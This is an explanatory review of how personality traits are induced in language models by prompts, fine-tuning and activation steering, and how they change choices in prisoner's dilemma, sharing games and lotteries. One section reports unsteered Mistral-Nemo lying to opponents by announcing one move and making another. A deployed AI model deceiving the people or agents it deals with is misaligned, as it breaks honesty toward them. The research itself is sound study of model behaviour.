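# Induced personality traits and their effects on language model choices in games and agentic tasks

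## Personality traits, ways of inducing them, and what counts as a changed choice

A large language model is a program trained on text to continue the text it is given. Trait induction is any deliberate attempt to make such a model express more or less of a personality trait, such as warmth or caution. Researchers started with questionnaires, asking whether a model instructed to be outgoing would describe itself as outgoing. It usually does, but whether it also decides differently is harder to establish. Many models now work as agents that make offers, place bets, run software and follow or break rules on someone's behalf. An induced trait changes what these agents do only if it affects their decisions as well as their wording.

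### What psychologists mean by a trait

In psychology, a trait is a relatively stable tendency in how a person behaves, thinks and feels across situations. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022) adopt this standard account in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, an early attempt to give models personality tests. Saying that someone has a trait is a claim about many occasions, including ones nobody has observed yet. A generous person will sometimes refuse to give, and someone who isn't generous may give once, so a single act doesn't establish whether a person has the trait.

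The Big Five is the most common trait model in this research. It places people on five continuous scales: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (self-discipline and reliability), extraversion (sociability and assertiveness), agreeableness (kindness, trust and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety, anger and low mood). Psychologists assumed that languages develop words for the important differences between people, so they collected those words and used statistics to find which ones cluster. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) recounts that Allport and Odbert's 1936 list contained nearly 18,000 English adjectives. This history helps explain why a few adjectives can change a model's behavior so easily. It also creates a difficulty, because many trait words also describe behavior.

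Five of HEXACO's six dimensions are close to the Big Five, and the sixth, honesty-humility, covers sincerity, fairness and a lack of greed. The sixth dimension matters for experiments with money because it includes some tendencies, such as not exploiting a partner, that are part of agreeableness in the Big Five.

The Dark Triad is narrower and consists of Machiavellianism (cynical, calculated manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). Psychologists measure all three by degree in the general population, so a high score is not a diagnosis.

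### Writing the trait into the prompt

The easiest method is a persona prompt, which is text in the model's context that describes who it should be. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) builds its prompts from 104 adjectives that mark the low and high ends of the Big Five. Each prompt has an instruction to "respond in a way that matches this description", then a few neutral biographical lines, then a sentence such as "I'm extraverted, energetic, talkative, bold, active, assertive, and adventurous." Qualifiers set the intensity of the trait, with nine levels in all. For example, "a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic" targets a level slightly below the middle, and "extremely" targets the ends.

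A descriptive prompt instead gives the model a short description of a person who has the trait. To generate one, Jiang and colleagues start with the bare instruction "You are a/an X person", replace the name of the trait with keywords from psychology, and then have the model itself write a few sentences about a person who fits those keywords. They put this description before the task. An invented example for agreeableness might read: "You find it easy to see another person's side. You assume that people mean well, and you would sooner let a small slight pass than start an argument." On GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), average agreeableness on a five-point questionnaire was 3.58 with no persona, 4.46 with the bare instruction and 5.00 with the generated description.

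### Training on trait-consistent text

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on selected text, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning in *BIG5-CHAT* because they distrusted persona prompts. Many of these prompts reuse items from the questionnaires later used to test the model, and a line like "You are the life of the party" describes human social behavior that means little to a language model.

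Their dataset, BIG5-CHAT, holds 100,000 short dialogues. To make it they took 846,304 Facebook posts with the Big Five scores of the people who wrote them, reduced each score to "high" or "low", and trained five copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the posts, one copy per trait. They then drew 10,000 everyday scenes from SODA, a collection of dialogues that GPT-3.5 wrote, kept one speaker's line and generated new replies for the other. At each step of a reply, a base model and the trait-trained copy both score every candidate for the next word-piece, and the system combines the scores:

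$$z_{\text{combined}} = z_{\text{base}} + \gamma\, z_{\text{expert}}$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how strongly the trait-trained copy influences the output. Each scene yields ten replies, a high and a low version for each of five traits. Li and colleagues then trained Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on these replies, using either plain imitation (supervised fine-tuning) or direct preference optimization, which rewards the reply at the wanted level over the one at the opposite level.

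Supervised fine-tuning induced traits slightly more strongly than prompting did. On a 44-item questionnaire given to the 70-billion-parameter model, both methods raised "high" traits to an average of 5.0 out of 5, while "low" traits averaged 1.6 with an ordinary instruction and 1.3 with fine-tuning. However, the fine-tuned models still received an instruction with the trait's name and level at test time. The experiment therefore compares prompting alone with prompting a model that was trained on such instructions, and it does not show how much of the personality would remain without the instruction.

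### Steering the activations

Activation steering leaves both the prompt and the weights alone. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and after each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every word-piece, its activations. Steering adds something to that list while the model runs. Chen and colleagues in 2025 gave the name "persona vectors" to directions of this kind that an automatic procedure derives from a plain-language description of a trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, follow the same recipe:

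1. Write contrasting instructions, some that call for the trait and some that call for its absence, and put the same questions to the model under both.
2. Record the activations at one layer while the model answers, and average them over the words of each answer.
3. Average again over all the trait-expressing answers and, separately, over all the others. Subtract the second average from the first.

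In symbols, with $D^+$ and $D^-$ for the two sets of answers and $h(x)$ for the average activation over answer $x$:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

Whatever the two sets have in common, such as the topic of the questions, largely cancels. What remains is, one hopes, the trait. Steering then applies

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the model's activation at the chosen layer, $v$ is the vector just derived, $\alpha$ is a number that the experimenter picks to set the strength, and $h'$ is what the next layer receives in place of $h$. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for agreeable answers and (1, 2) for disagreeable ones. Then $v$ is (2, −1), and with $\alpha = 0.5$ an activation of (2, 2) becomes (3, 1.5). At $\alpha = 0$ nothing happens, which supplies a natural baseline. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses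 the trait, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions a further use, monitoring a model for the trait without altering it.

Values of $\alpha$ aren't comparable between studies that scale the vector differently. Zeng and colleagues multiply the raw vector by up to 2.5. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, first normalize the vector to unit length and then scale it by the activation's length, so a strength of 0.2 adds a vector one fifth as long as the activation.

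The recipe can also fail at the first step. Zeng and colleagues tried to get a vector for "evil" from the open model gpt-oss-20b, but the model refused to write evil answers, so the first set was empty.

Steering that is too strong degrades a model's answers. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 grade the answers from 0 to 100. As steering strength increased, expression of the behaviour rose, peaked at low to moderate strength and then fell, while coherence fell throughout. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting the same model scored 87.9, but across all 50 behaviours coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. An agent this incoherent may give its money away because it has lost track of the task. Zai and colleagues guard against this by discarding any setting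 at which the model completes fewer than 80% of its tasks.

### Four outcomes

"The induction worked" can mean four different things.

Inducing a trait may change the tone of a model's writing. Serapio-García and colleagues had models write social media updates under persona prompts, then used separate software to estimate personality from the text. Across the four models that wrote updates, the average correlation between the trait level in the prompt and the level in the writing ranged from 0.68 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking. They present this as behaviour in a real-world task, which may be right for a bot whose only job is to post. But writing such a post doesn't require the model to give anything up or reject an alternative.

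An induced trait may change the model's questionnaire answers. These self-reports can follow from the prompt almost by definition, since a model that has just read "I'm cooperative" needs to infer little to agree with "I value cooperation over competition". Many studies go little further than self-report. *Personality Vector* (2025), which induces traits by merging model weights, relies mainly on questionnaire answers and word use in self-introductions. Jiang and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write short essays on what it would feel and do in imagined situations, and human readers recognised the induced agreeableness in 88% of judgements. However, these essays only describe actions and don't show the model taking them.

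An induced trait may change the model's actions. The model commits to one of several options by sending a sum, accepting an offer or executing a command, and the task records which one, so nobody has to interpret the model's style.

Finally, the changed actions may generalise to situations the experimenter did not have in mind when writing the persona. Only this outcome matches what psychologists mean by a trait. Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. For example, a model's questionnaire answers can change without its behaviour changing.

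### An agent with ten dollars

In an invented example, an agent whose prompt describes it as "agreeable: kind, generous and cooperative" receives $10, decides alone how much to give a stranger, and gives $5. We can learn nothing about agreeableness from this choice without five controls.

To test whether a persona changed a choice, researchers can run the same agent on the same task without the persona. If the agent passes $5 either way, the persona did not change the choice. This is plausible for an agreeable persona because developers already train assistants to be pleasant. Li and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model scored 4.6 out of 5 on agreeableness with no persona, 4.9 when instructed to be highly agreeable, and 1.5 when instructed to be disagreeable. A study that compares only agreeable and disagreeable agents will find a large gap and may credit it to the agreeable persona, even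 though the disagreeable persona caused nearly all of it.

The experiment also needs a manipulation check, a test of whether the induced trait shows up. Without one, an unchanged split could mean either that agreeableness has no bearing on sharing or that the model never became more agreeable. Models differ a lot in how well they take on a trait. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) scored four models on this after giving them simple trait prompts; GPT-4 reached 95.2 and Llama2-7B-chat 73.3. *Psychometric Personality Shaping* checks for the induced trait by giving a standard Big Five questionnaire to every model it tests on safety benchmarks. The agreeableness scores below are on scales from 1 to 5 but come from different questionnaires, so the distance between low and high within a row means more than a comparison down a column.

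| Model | No persona | Prompt for low | Prompt for high | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | – | 2.33 | 3.27 | Serapio-García and colleagues |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | – | 1.23 | 4.69 | Serapio-García and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | – | 1.07 | 4.66 | Serapio-García and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.0 | 2.4 | 4.9 | Li and colleagues |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 4.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | Li and colleagues |

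Inducing one trait can change others, so a good check measures those as well. When Jiang and colleagues made GPT-3.5 agreeable, its conscientiousness rose from 3.83 to 4.75 and its neuroticism fell from 3.12 to 1.71. Either of these changes, or the increase in agreeableness, might explain a more generous split of money. Personality prompts can also affect competence. In Li and colleagues' tests, the larger Llama model averaged 59.8 on mathematics benchmarks without a persona and 29.1 with a prompt for high neuroticism. An agent that struggles with arithmetic may divide money oddly for reasons unrelated to temperament.

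Next, the experimenter should paraphrase the trait description. Models are sensitive to wording, so an effect that appears under one phrasing but disappears under a synonymous one is due to the wording rather than the trait. Serapio-García and colleagues combined every trait level with 50 different biographies, which is far better than using a single prompt, but they kept the adjectives for each level the same, and rewording those would be a stricter test.

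The description should also avoid words that name the action being measured. "Generous" and "unselfish" come close to naming the act of giving money to a stranger, and both are in Serapio-García and colleagues' list of agreeableness markers, along with "altruistic" and "cooperative". An agent that reads "generous" and gives away half the money may only be following an instruction. This problem is called lexical leakage, and some experiments test for it directly. The remedy is a portrait like the one about seeing another person's side, which mentions neither money nor giving. But agreeableness is partly a matter of how one treats others, so a description that leaves out all conduct may no longer describe agreeableness. Other methods of inducing traits have the same problem. A steering vector, for example, is derived from answers to instructions that describe the trait, and if those instructions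 are to be generous, the vector may encode little besides generosity.

A second task comes last, with the same structure but a different setting. The agent might control ten hours of computing time that another team also needs. It again decides alone how to divide a fixed amount and gains nothing by giving, but it now shares computing time with another team instead of dollars with a stranger.

Suppose the agent passes $3 without a persona and $5 with one. If it still passes between $4 and $5 both when the persona is paraphrased and when the portrait contains no action words, and it also gives up more computing time than the baseline agent, then the effect doesn't depend on one word, and "trait" is a fair shorthand for it. If the gift falls back to $3 when the word "generous" is removed, the agent was following an instruction. Even the first result wouldn't show that the disposition exists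 without the prompt.

### Which model

The evidence on induced traits comes from models of very different ages and sizes. Jiang and colleagues induced traits in a GPT-3.5 model, which newer systems have long surpassed. Steering requires access to a model's activations, so outside researchers use models with public weights, usually small ones such as Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Serapio-García and colleagues gave two Big Five questionnaires to 18 models and checked whether the results agreed. The average correlation was 0.90 for Flan-PaLM 540B, which was trained to follow instructions, but only 0.05 for PaLM 62B, which was not, so PaLM 62B's "personality scores" measured nothing stable. Extending a result about induced traits from the tested model to a larger or newer one therefore requires a new experiment.

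## Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and sharing games

In the prisoner's dilemma, unlike in the ten-dollar example, another player can take advantage of the agent's generosity. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Researchers usually repeat the game with the same two players, who see the earlier moves and can reciprocate cooperation or defection. Agreeable people tend to cooperate more in such games, so agreeableness is the obvious trait to try inducing in a language model.

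*Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (Ong, Lye and colleagues, 2025) steered each of the Big Five traits in Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407, an open 12-billion-parameter model, while it played ten-round games. Payoffs are years in prison, so lower numbers are better.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
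| Model cooperates | 1 year each | Model 5, opponent 0 |
| Model defects | Model 0, opponent 5 | 3 years each |

### Steering Mistral-Nemo toward agreeableness

Ong and colleagues derived each vector from contrasting prompts that assigned the model a personality with either 100% or 0% of the trait. They took the first principal component of the differences in activations, which is the direction that accounts for the most variation among them, rather than the average. During play, they multiplied this direction by 3.5 and added it to a band of middle layers at every token. The model reasoned step by step before each move.

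The experiments used three setups. In the first, the model played against simple programs that always cooperated, always defected, or chose at random with a defection probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The second added one-word messages. The program announced a randomly chosen move, the model announced a move and picked its real one, and the program could then switch from its announced move. An "altruistic" program and a "selfish" program responded differently to the model's announcement. In the third setup, the opponent was also a steered language model.

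From the first two setups they calculated five rates. The table gives medians for the unsteered model and for the model steered toward agreeableness.

| Rate | Opponent | What it counts | Unsteered | Agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troublemaking | Always cooperates | Defecting after the opponent cooperated | above 0 | 0.00 |
| Exploitability | Always defects | Cooperating although the opponent defects | 0.00 | 0.44 |
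| Forgiveness | Random | Cooperating once the opponent returns to cooperation after a defection | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Retaliation | Random | Defecting in response to a defection | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Lying | Altruistic program | Announcing one move and making the other | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Lying | Selfish program | Announcing one move and making the other | 0.70 | 0.10 |

In the typical unsteered game, the model punished every defection and never accepted a return to cooperation. Steering toward agreeableness made it much less harsh. Agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness each reduced troublemaking, or defection against a cooperative partner, to zero. Agreeableness also made the model easier for a hostile partner to exploit, and this increase was the largest for any trait.

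I would be more careful about the lying rate, because its drop under steering may just reflect the rise in cooperation. Ong and colleagues conclude that agreeableness and conscientiousness promote honesty (conscientious steering cut median lying to 0.10 and 0.20 against the two programs). But the altruistic program ends up making whatever move the model announced, and the selfish one always defects. A player who wants the shortest sentence should therefore defect against both, and announce cooperation first against the altruistic one. The unsteered model's lying is roughly what the payoffs reward. A model that always announces cooperation and then cooperates has a lying rate of zero, whether or not it tends toward honesty. To distinguish honesty from cooperation, it would help to know how often the steered model announced a defection and then carried it out.

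In the third setup, two agreeable players together served 60% fewer years than two unsteered players. That is close to the maximum reduction of 67%, which a pair would reach by going from mutual defection in all ten rounds (60 years in total) to mutual cooperation in all ten (20 years).

### What exploitability costs

Against a constant defector, a cooperating player serves 5 years in a round and a defecting player serves 3. If the model cooperates in a share $q$ of ten rounds, its sentence in years is

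$$Y(q) = 10\,[\,5q + 3(1-q)\,] = 30 + 20q$$

The unsteered model, with $q = 0$, serves 30 years. At $q = 0.44$, the model's sentence rises by 8.8 years to 38.8, while the defector's falls by 13.2 years, from 30 to 16.8.

Whether this leaves the agreeable agent worse off overall depends on its opponents. Suppose some always defect, and the rest always cooperate with the agreeable agent but would always defect against the unsteered model. The agreeable agent serves 8.8 more years than the unsteered model against each constant defector and 20 fewer with each of the others, so it serves less time overall unless more than about 69% of its opponents are constant defectors. But this assumption favours the agreeable agent. With a partner who cooperates unconditionally, a constant defector would serve no time, whereas the agreeable agent serves 10 years. An opponent who can recognise an agreeable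 agent also has a reason to start defecting, so the share of defectors may not stay fixed.

The games between steered models show the same conflict. Ong and colleagues found that players steered toward agreeableness or conscientiousness had the lowest combined prison sentences but consistently did worst when their sentences were compared with their opponents'. The designer of a multi-agent system would welcome the lower total, but a customer whose agent received the longer sentence might not.

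A player can cooperate without serving so many extra years. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Under these payoffs, a player using it serves 10 years against another tit-for-tat player and 32 against a constant defector, only 2 more than by always defecting. It gets the full benefit of cooperation with so little added time because it responds to what the opponent does. Steering was a cruder change because it made Mistral-Nemo more likely to cooperate after both friendly and hostile moves.

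### Did the vector already contain "cooperate"?

The contrastive prompts in Ong and colleagues' appendix contain the trait's name, a percentage and a reference to the Big Five, but no words for cooperating, sharing or trusting.

That rules out lexical leakage in the prompt text, but the trait name is still associated with cooperation. Ong and colleagues describe agreeable people as "cooperative, polite, kind, and friendly", and psychology texts in the model's training data presumably contain many similar descriptions. The game then labels its two moves "cooperate" and "defect". A vector that merely made the word "cooperate" more likely could produce much of the result without changing how the model treats other players. Relabeling the moves with neutral letters would be an easy way to test this, as would a sharing task that never uses the word.

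A second worry is that some of the measured cooperation may come from bad reasoning. Ong and colleagues chose the multiplier of 3.5 to maximise the effect, and they report neither a questionnaire check nor a coherence score for the steered model. One of their sample answers, from a model steered toward conscientiousness, recommends always cooperating "even if Prisoner B consistently defects" as the best long-run strategy. Over ten rounds, this would lead to 50 years in prison instead of 30. A person might accept the longer sentence on principle, but this answer gets the payoffs wrong.

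A model that already cooperates in most rounds has less room to become more cooperative. Before any steering, Ong and colleagues had three open models play, and median cooperation ranged from 0.10 for Gemma 2 9B to 0.70 for Llama 3.1 8B. They then steered only Mistral-Nemo, using one payoff table.

### When words and choices disagree

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, distinguished what a steered model writes from what it chooses. They used Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, and mostly single-decision games. The Dictator Game is like the ten-dollar example, but with $100 to divide. In the Ultimatum Game, the other player can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. In the Trust Game, the amount the model sends is tripled, and the recipient decides how much to return. In the Apology Game, the model has cost the other player $100 and decides how much to pay in compensation.

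They took three measurements. GPT-4.1-mini rated each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expressed the trait. The same model extracted the actual choice, such as the number of dollars. The third measurement was internal: the projection of the model's average activation $a$ onto the trait vector $x$, which is large when the activation points in the trait's direction:

$$s = \langle a, x \rangle$$

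The projection is much more informative when a prompt has caused the change than when steering has, because adding $\beta x$ at the measured layer raises the projection there by $\beta \lVert x \rVert^2$ regardless of what the model does next. Sun and Zhang therefore report projections for prompted responses, 50 per game in each of eleven conditions. Five prompts that call for altruism raised both the ratings and the projections, while five that call for self-interest left both about where they were with no such prompt. Either the model was already selfish by default, or selfishness isn't simply the opposite end of the altruism direction.

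Steering toward altruism raised the average gift in the Dictator Game from $15 without steering to $55 at a strength of 3, more than half of the money. However, this vector has a leakage problem that the Mistral-Nemo vectors avoid. The instructions used to create it call for generous and self-sacrificing behaviour and praise giving without expecting anything back, which comes close to describing the game's generous option.

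In several places the measurements disagreed:

- In the Apology Game, the altruism rating tripled between strengths 0 and 5, but the compensation rose by only 50%.
- Steering away from altruism made the model slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2. Beyond that, its offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games went up again, a reversal that the ratings did not clearly show.
- A vector for forgiveness raised the forgiveness ratings in every game. Yet in the Trust Game, in a game about choosing a partner, and in one where the model could pay $5 to make a greedy player lose $15, its choices became less forgiving.

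The Trust Game responses suggest how this happens. With strong steering, the model wrote about rebuilding confidence after a betrayal and sent around $30 as a careful first step. Without steering, it tended to sympathise with the other player's difficulties, consider the possible profit and send more. One could argue that a forgiving but sensible person would also send $30, so the dollar amount may be a poor measure of forgiveness, but the same argument doesn't work for paying to punish someone.

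Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, found a similar gap. Models prompted to have selfish personalities changed their justifications when they received an unfair offer, but still accepted about 80% of the time. Scoring only the text of an agent's reasoning can therefore give the wrong size for a trait effect, and sometimes the wrong direction.

Sun and Zhang also built a vector for expecting altruism from others. It changed the model's predictions about another player's generosity more than the ordinary altruism vector did, which suggests that the model represents its own generosity and that of others at least partly separately. The distinction matters in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player may cooperate out of kindness or because it expects cooperation in return. An agreeable persona usually includes both kindness and trust, so the cooperation rate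 alone doesn't show which of them led the model to cooperate.

### Prompts that call the player cooperative

Persona prompts make leakage easier to see because anyone can read them. *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior* (Suzuki and Arita, 2023) simulated evolution using agents whose "genes" were written descriptions of cooperative or selfish personalities. A language model turned each description into a strategy for the prisoner's dilemma, and descriptions that earned more points spread. The words in the evolved descriptions matched the agents' behaviour well. This match is useful for simulating evolution, but it doesn't show whether the model had adopted a trait or followed a description of how to play.

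Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, used a better set of comparisons to test GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5. They gave each model a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. Each model then played ten games of ten rounds against each of five fixed strategies, once with no personality text and once with a prompt that reported its own questionnaire scores. Finally, they set one trait score at a time to 1 or 5 and left the other four at their measured values. The payoffs here are points, so higher is better. Each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

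Agreeableness had by far the largest effect in all three models. With agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with anyone. This action collapse lost them points. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects scores 14 points, while one who always cooperates scores 30. The persona overrode the goal given in the game prompt, which was to collect as many points as possible in the long run.

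Setting agreeableness to 5 had less effect than setting it to 1, and the prompt wording helps explain why. The three models' measured scores were between 4.15 and 4.31, which the prompt describes as "generally cooperative and trusting". A score of 5 only changes "generally" to "highly", while a score of 1 reverses the description to "highly competitive and skeptical", with a strong priority on self-interest.

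The same wording complicates the comparison with prompts that contain no personality text. Telling a model its own personality score adds the word "cooperative" to the prompt of a game whose friendly move is labeled "Cooperate". The model does cooperate more as a result, but a plain request to be cooperative might have had the same effect.

When GPT-3.5-turbo received its own profile, it cooperated much more with constant defectors and random players, and its earnings fell. GPT-4o also became easier to exploit, though its cooperation rose more with random players than with constant defectors. GPT-5's cooperation with constant defectors hardly changed. Without a profile, GPT-5 often cooperated until the last round and then defected, when the opponent could no longer respond. With the profile, it mostly stopped making this final defection, which is worth 2 points against a cooperating opponent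 under the game's payoffs.

Sakai and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models can accept a cooperative persona and still protect themselves. The pattern fits that reading, and it suggests that agreeableness doesn't have to make a model exploitable, as it did with steered Mistral-Nemo. But the study tested only three models from one company, with ten games per condition, and ran GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting. It also varied the prompt, while the Mistral-Nemo study varied the activations, so the two studies differ in more than model generation.

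### When the choice of model matters more

Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, gave 20 Portuguese-language personas to four small open models. Each agent talked with a partner run by GPT-4.1 mini and then chose to split or steal, with the same points as in the GPT experiments. Across 160 sessions of 15 rounds, both players split in about 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Two of the models, phi4 and Ministral 3 3B, split in every round of most sessions, so the personas can't have made much difference to their choices. Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 e4b varied more.

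Personas written as trusting or dutiful cooperated most consistently, and the two "analytical" personas exploited their partner most. There was no condition without a persona, so the 74% may largely reflect the models' defaults. The trait labels are also questionable, because Leon and colleagues wrote the backstories first and then had Claude Opus 4.6 sort them by Big Five profile. Several backstories describe specific behaviour. One character refuses to take advantage of anyone even at his own expense, which in this game amounts to an instruction to split. One of the two analytical characters loves taking risks, which could account for some of that group's stealing.

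### Personality types and groups of agents

*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) used the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into sixteen types by four either-or distinctions. One of these separates "thinking" types, who supposedly decide by logic, from "feeling" types, who give more weight to people and harmony. LLaMA-3.2-3B played a 20-round prisoner's dilemma ten times for every pairing of types. Feeling types cooperated in 76.4% of rounds and thinking types in 21.7%. Without personality information, the model cooperated in 7.4%.

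That control shows that the personas as a group raised cooperation well above the default. It doesn't isolate the effect of an agent's own persona, because agents in the main experiment also saw their opponent's type. When Qiu gave agents no personality but showed them their opponent's label, they cooperated more with opponents labeled as feeling types. When agents had personas but couldn't see their opponent's type, the gap in cooperation between feeling and thinking types remained.

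Some of the feeling-type descriptions include the phrase "Value harmony and cooperation", which clearly leaks the measured behavior into the prompt. When Qiu removed the descriptions and left only the type's code and nickname, the gap remained and became slightly sharper. The published Myers-Briggs descriptions gave a similar pattern. So the word "cooperation" isn't necessary for the effect, though a bare label may still evoke a stereotype that includes cooperating.

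Another test removed the record of earlier rounds, so agents could no longer reward or punish each other, yet average cooperation barely changed, from 49.0% to 49.3%. The personas seem to have set how often an agent cooperates while doing little to make cooperation depend on the opponent's record. Such an agent is easy to exploit, which is consistent with thinking types averaging 45.5 points per game and feeling types 41.2.

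That ranking changes with the model and the game. On Gemma 3 4B, feeling types cooperated in 57.8% of rounds and thinking types in 2.1%, and feeling types earned more (35.5 points against 31.5). Thinking types cooperated so rarely that they mostly punished one another. On LLaMA, feeling types also earned more in the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is the best outcome for each player. In Snowdrift, where cooperating is the better response to a defector, the two groups' earnings did not differ significantly. Feeling types cooperated more in all three games, which is some evidence of generalisation, although every game offered the same two words as moves.

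Qiu also placed 50 agents in a network where a few "hubs" have many more connections than the rest. The best-connected 10% all had the same personality, either ESFJ (a sociable feeling type) or ENTJ (a commanding thinking type). The table shows cooperation across the whole network for three random seeds, which change the connections and the placement of the other personalities.

| Seed | Mixed personalities | ESFJ hubs | ENTJ hubs |
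|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 43.8% | 67.5% | 28.0% |
| 100 | 56.5% | 70.4% | 36.8% |
| 2026 | 49.2% | 54.8% | 27.5% |

The main result, a rise in cooperation from 28% to 67%, compares uncooperative hubs with cooperative ones on the first seed. Compared with the mixed network, cooperative hubs raised cooperation by 24, 14 and 6 percentage points across the three seeds, while uncooperative hubs lowered it by 16, 20 and 22. Part of each change comes directly from the hubs' own moves, which count in the average, and hubs play more games than other agents. Measuring the hubs' choices separately from their neighbours' would show how much of the cooperation spread.

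## Risk in lotteries, gambling and investment

The risk in a lottery, unlike the risk of cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, doesn't depend on another player. The prompt usually gives the odds, so researchers can compare an agent's choice with the lottery's expected value, which is its average payout over many plays. For example, a 50% chance of $100 has an expected value of $50. An agent that would swap that chance for a guaranteed $40 is risk-averse, and one that would refuse a guaranteed $60 is risk-seeking. If a persona changes an agent's attitude to risk, it should also change the guaranteed amount the agent would accept.

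### Prospect theory and its parameters

Hartley and colleagues (2025), in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, measured risk-taking in GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo with cumulative prospect theory. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed this theory to describe how people depart from expected value. It counts each outcome *x* as a gain or a loss from some reference point and gives it a subjective value:

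$$\text{gains } (x \ge 0):\quad v(x) = x^{\alpha}$$

$$\text{losses } (x < 0):\quad v(x) = -\lambda\,(-x)^{\beta}$$

It also replaces each probability *p* with a decision weight:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

To value a gamble, multiply each outcome's value by its weight and add up the results.

The parameter α controls attitudes to gains, and values below 1 mean risk aversion. Without probability weighting, a 50% chance of $100 has a value of 5 at α = 0.5, which is half the square root of 100. A certain $25 also has a value of 5, so $25 is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that is exactly as good as the gamble. The certainty equivalent rises to about $46 at α = 0.9 and reaches the gamble's expected value of $50 at α = 1.

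For losses, β has the opposite effect. At β = 0.5, a 50% chance of losing $100 is only as bad as a certain loss of $25, so the agent prefers that gamble to a certain loss of $50. λ measures loss aversion. With λ = 2 and no curvature, a coin toss that wins $150 or loses $100 has a value of 75 − 100 = −25, so the agent turns it down even though the toss gains $25 on average.

When γ is below 1, small probabilities count for too much and large ones for too little. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate for people was 0.61 for gains. At that value, a 5% chance gets a weight of about 13% and a 50% chance gets about 42%. Together with their median α of 0.88, this predicts a certainty equivalent of $37 for the 50% chance of $100. The median certainty equivalent among the 25 graduate students they tested was $36.

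### What openness did to GPT-4o

An earlier method offered language models seven sure amounts as alternatives to a gamble and recorded which ones they accepted. Hartley and colleagues found that this failed under personality prompts, because GPT-4o often accepted or rejected all seven. They instead asked the model to reason step by step and name the smallest amount it would take in place of the gamble, then searched for the parameters that best reproduced those amounts. This method is more stable, but naming an amount is closer to valuing a gamble than to committing to a choice.

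Without a persona, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o priced almost every gamble at its expected value, such as $50 for the 50% chance of $100. Hartley and colleagues then repeated the pricing on gambles that mixed gains with losses, using Serapio-García and colleagues' adjective prompts to set one trait at a time to one of five levels. The table gives the correlation between each trait's level in the prompt and each fitted parameter, with an asterisk for statistical significance.

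| Parameter | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α (gains) | 0.63* | −0.25 | 0.28* | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| β (losses) | 0.44* | −0.06 | 0.05 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| λ (loss aversion) | −0.55* | −0.30* | −0.46* | −0.68* | 0.37* |

Openness was the only trait that clearly affected both α and β. More open personas were less risk-averse about gains and less willing to gamble to escape losses, which matches the pattern Hartley and colleagues report from studies of people. They call openness the most influential trait, but agreeableness correlated more strongly with loss aversion.

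The correlations don't show how large the effect was in dollars. In a straight-line fit, α rose by 0.039 per level of openness, or about 0.31 from level 1 to level 9. If α ended at 1, it would have started near 0.69, and the price of the 50% chance of $100 would have risen from about $37 to $50. That would be a substantial increase, but $50 is only the gamble's expected value. Hartley and colleagues found that none of the personality prompts made GPT-4o risk-seeking about gains or risk-averse about losses.

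The prompt's adjectives suggest a reason for this limit. At the low end of openness, they describe the speaker as "unintelligent", "unanalytical" and "unsophisticated" as well as unimaginative, and at the high end as "intelligent" and "analytical". GPT-4o computes expected values by default. Describing it as unintelligent may move its prices away from those values, and describing it as intelligent may move them back. Both α and β would then rise toward 1 with openness, as they did, even if the model's taste for risk stayed the same.

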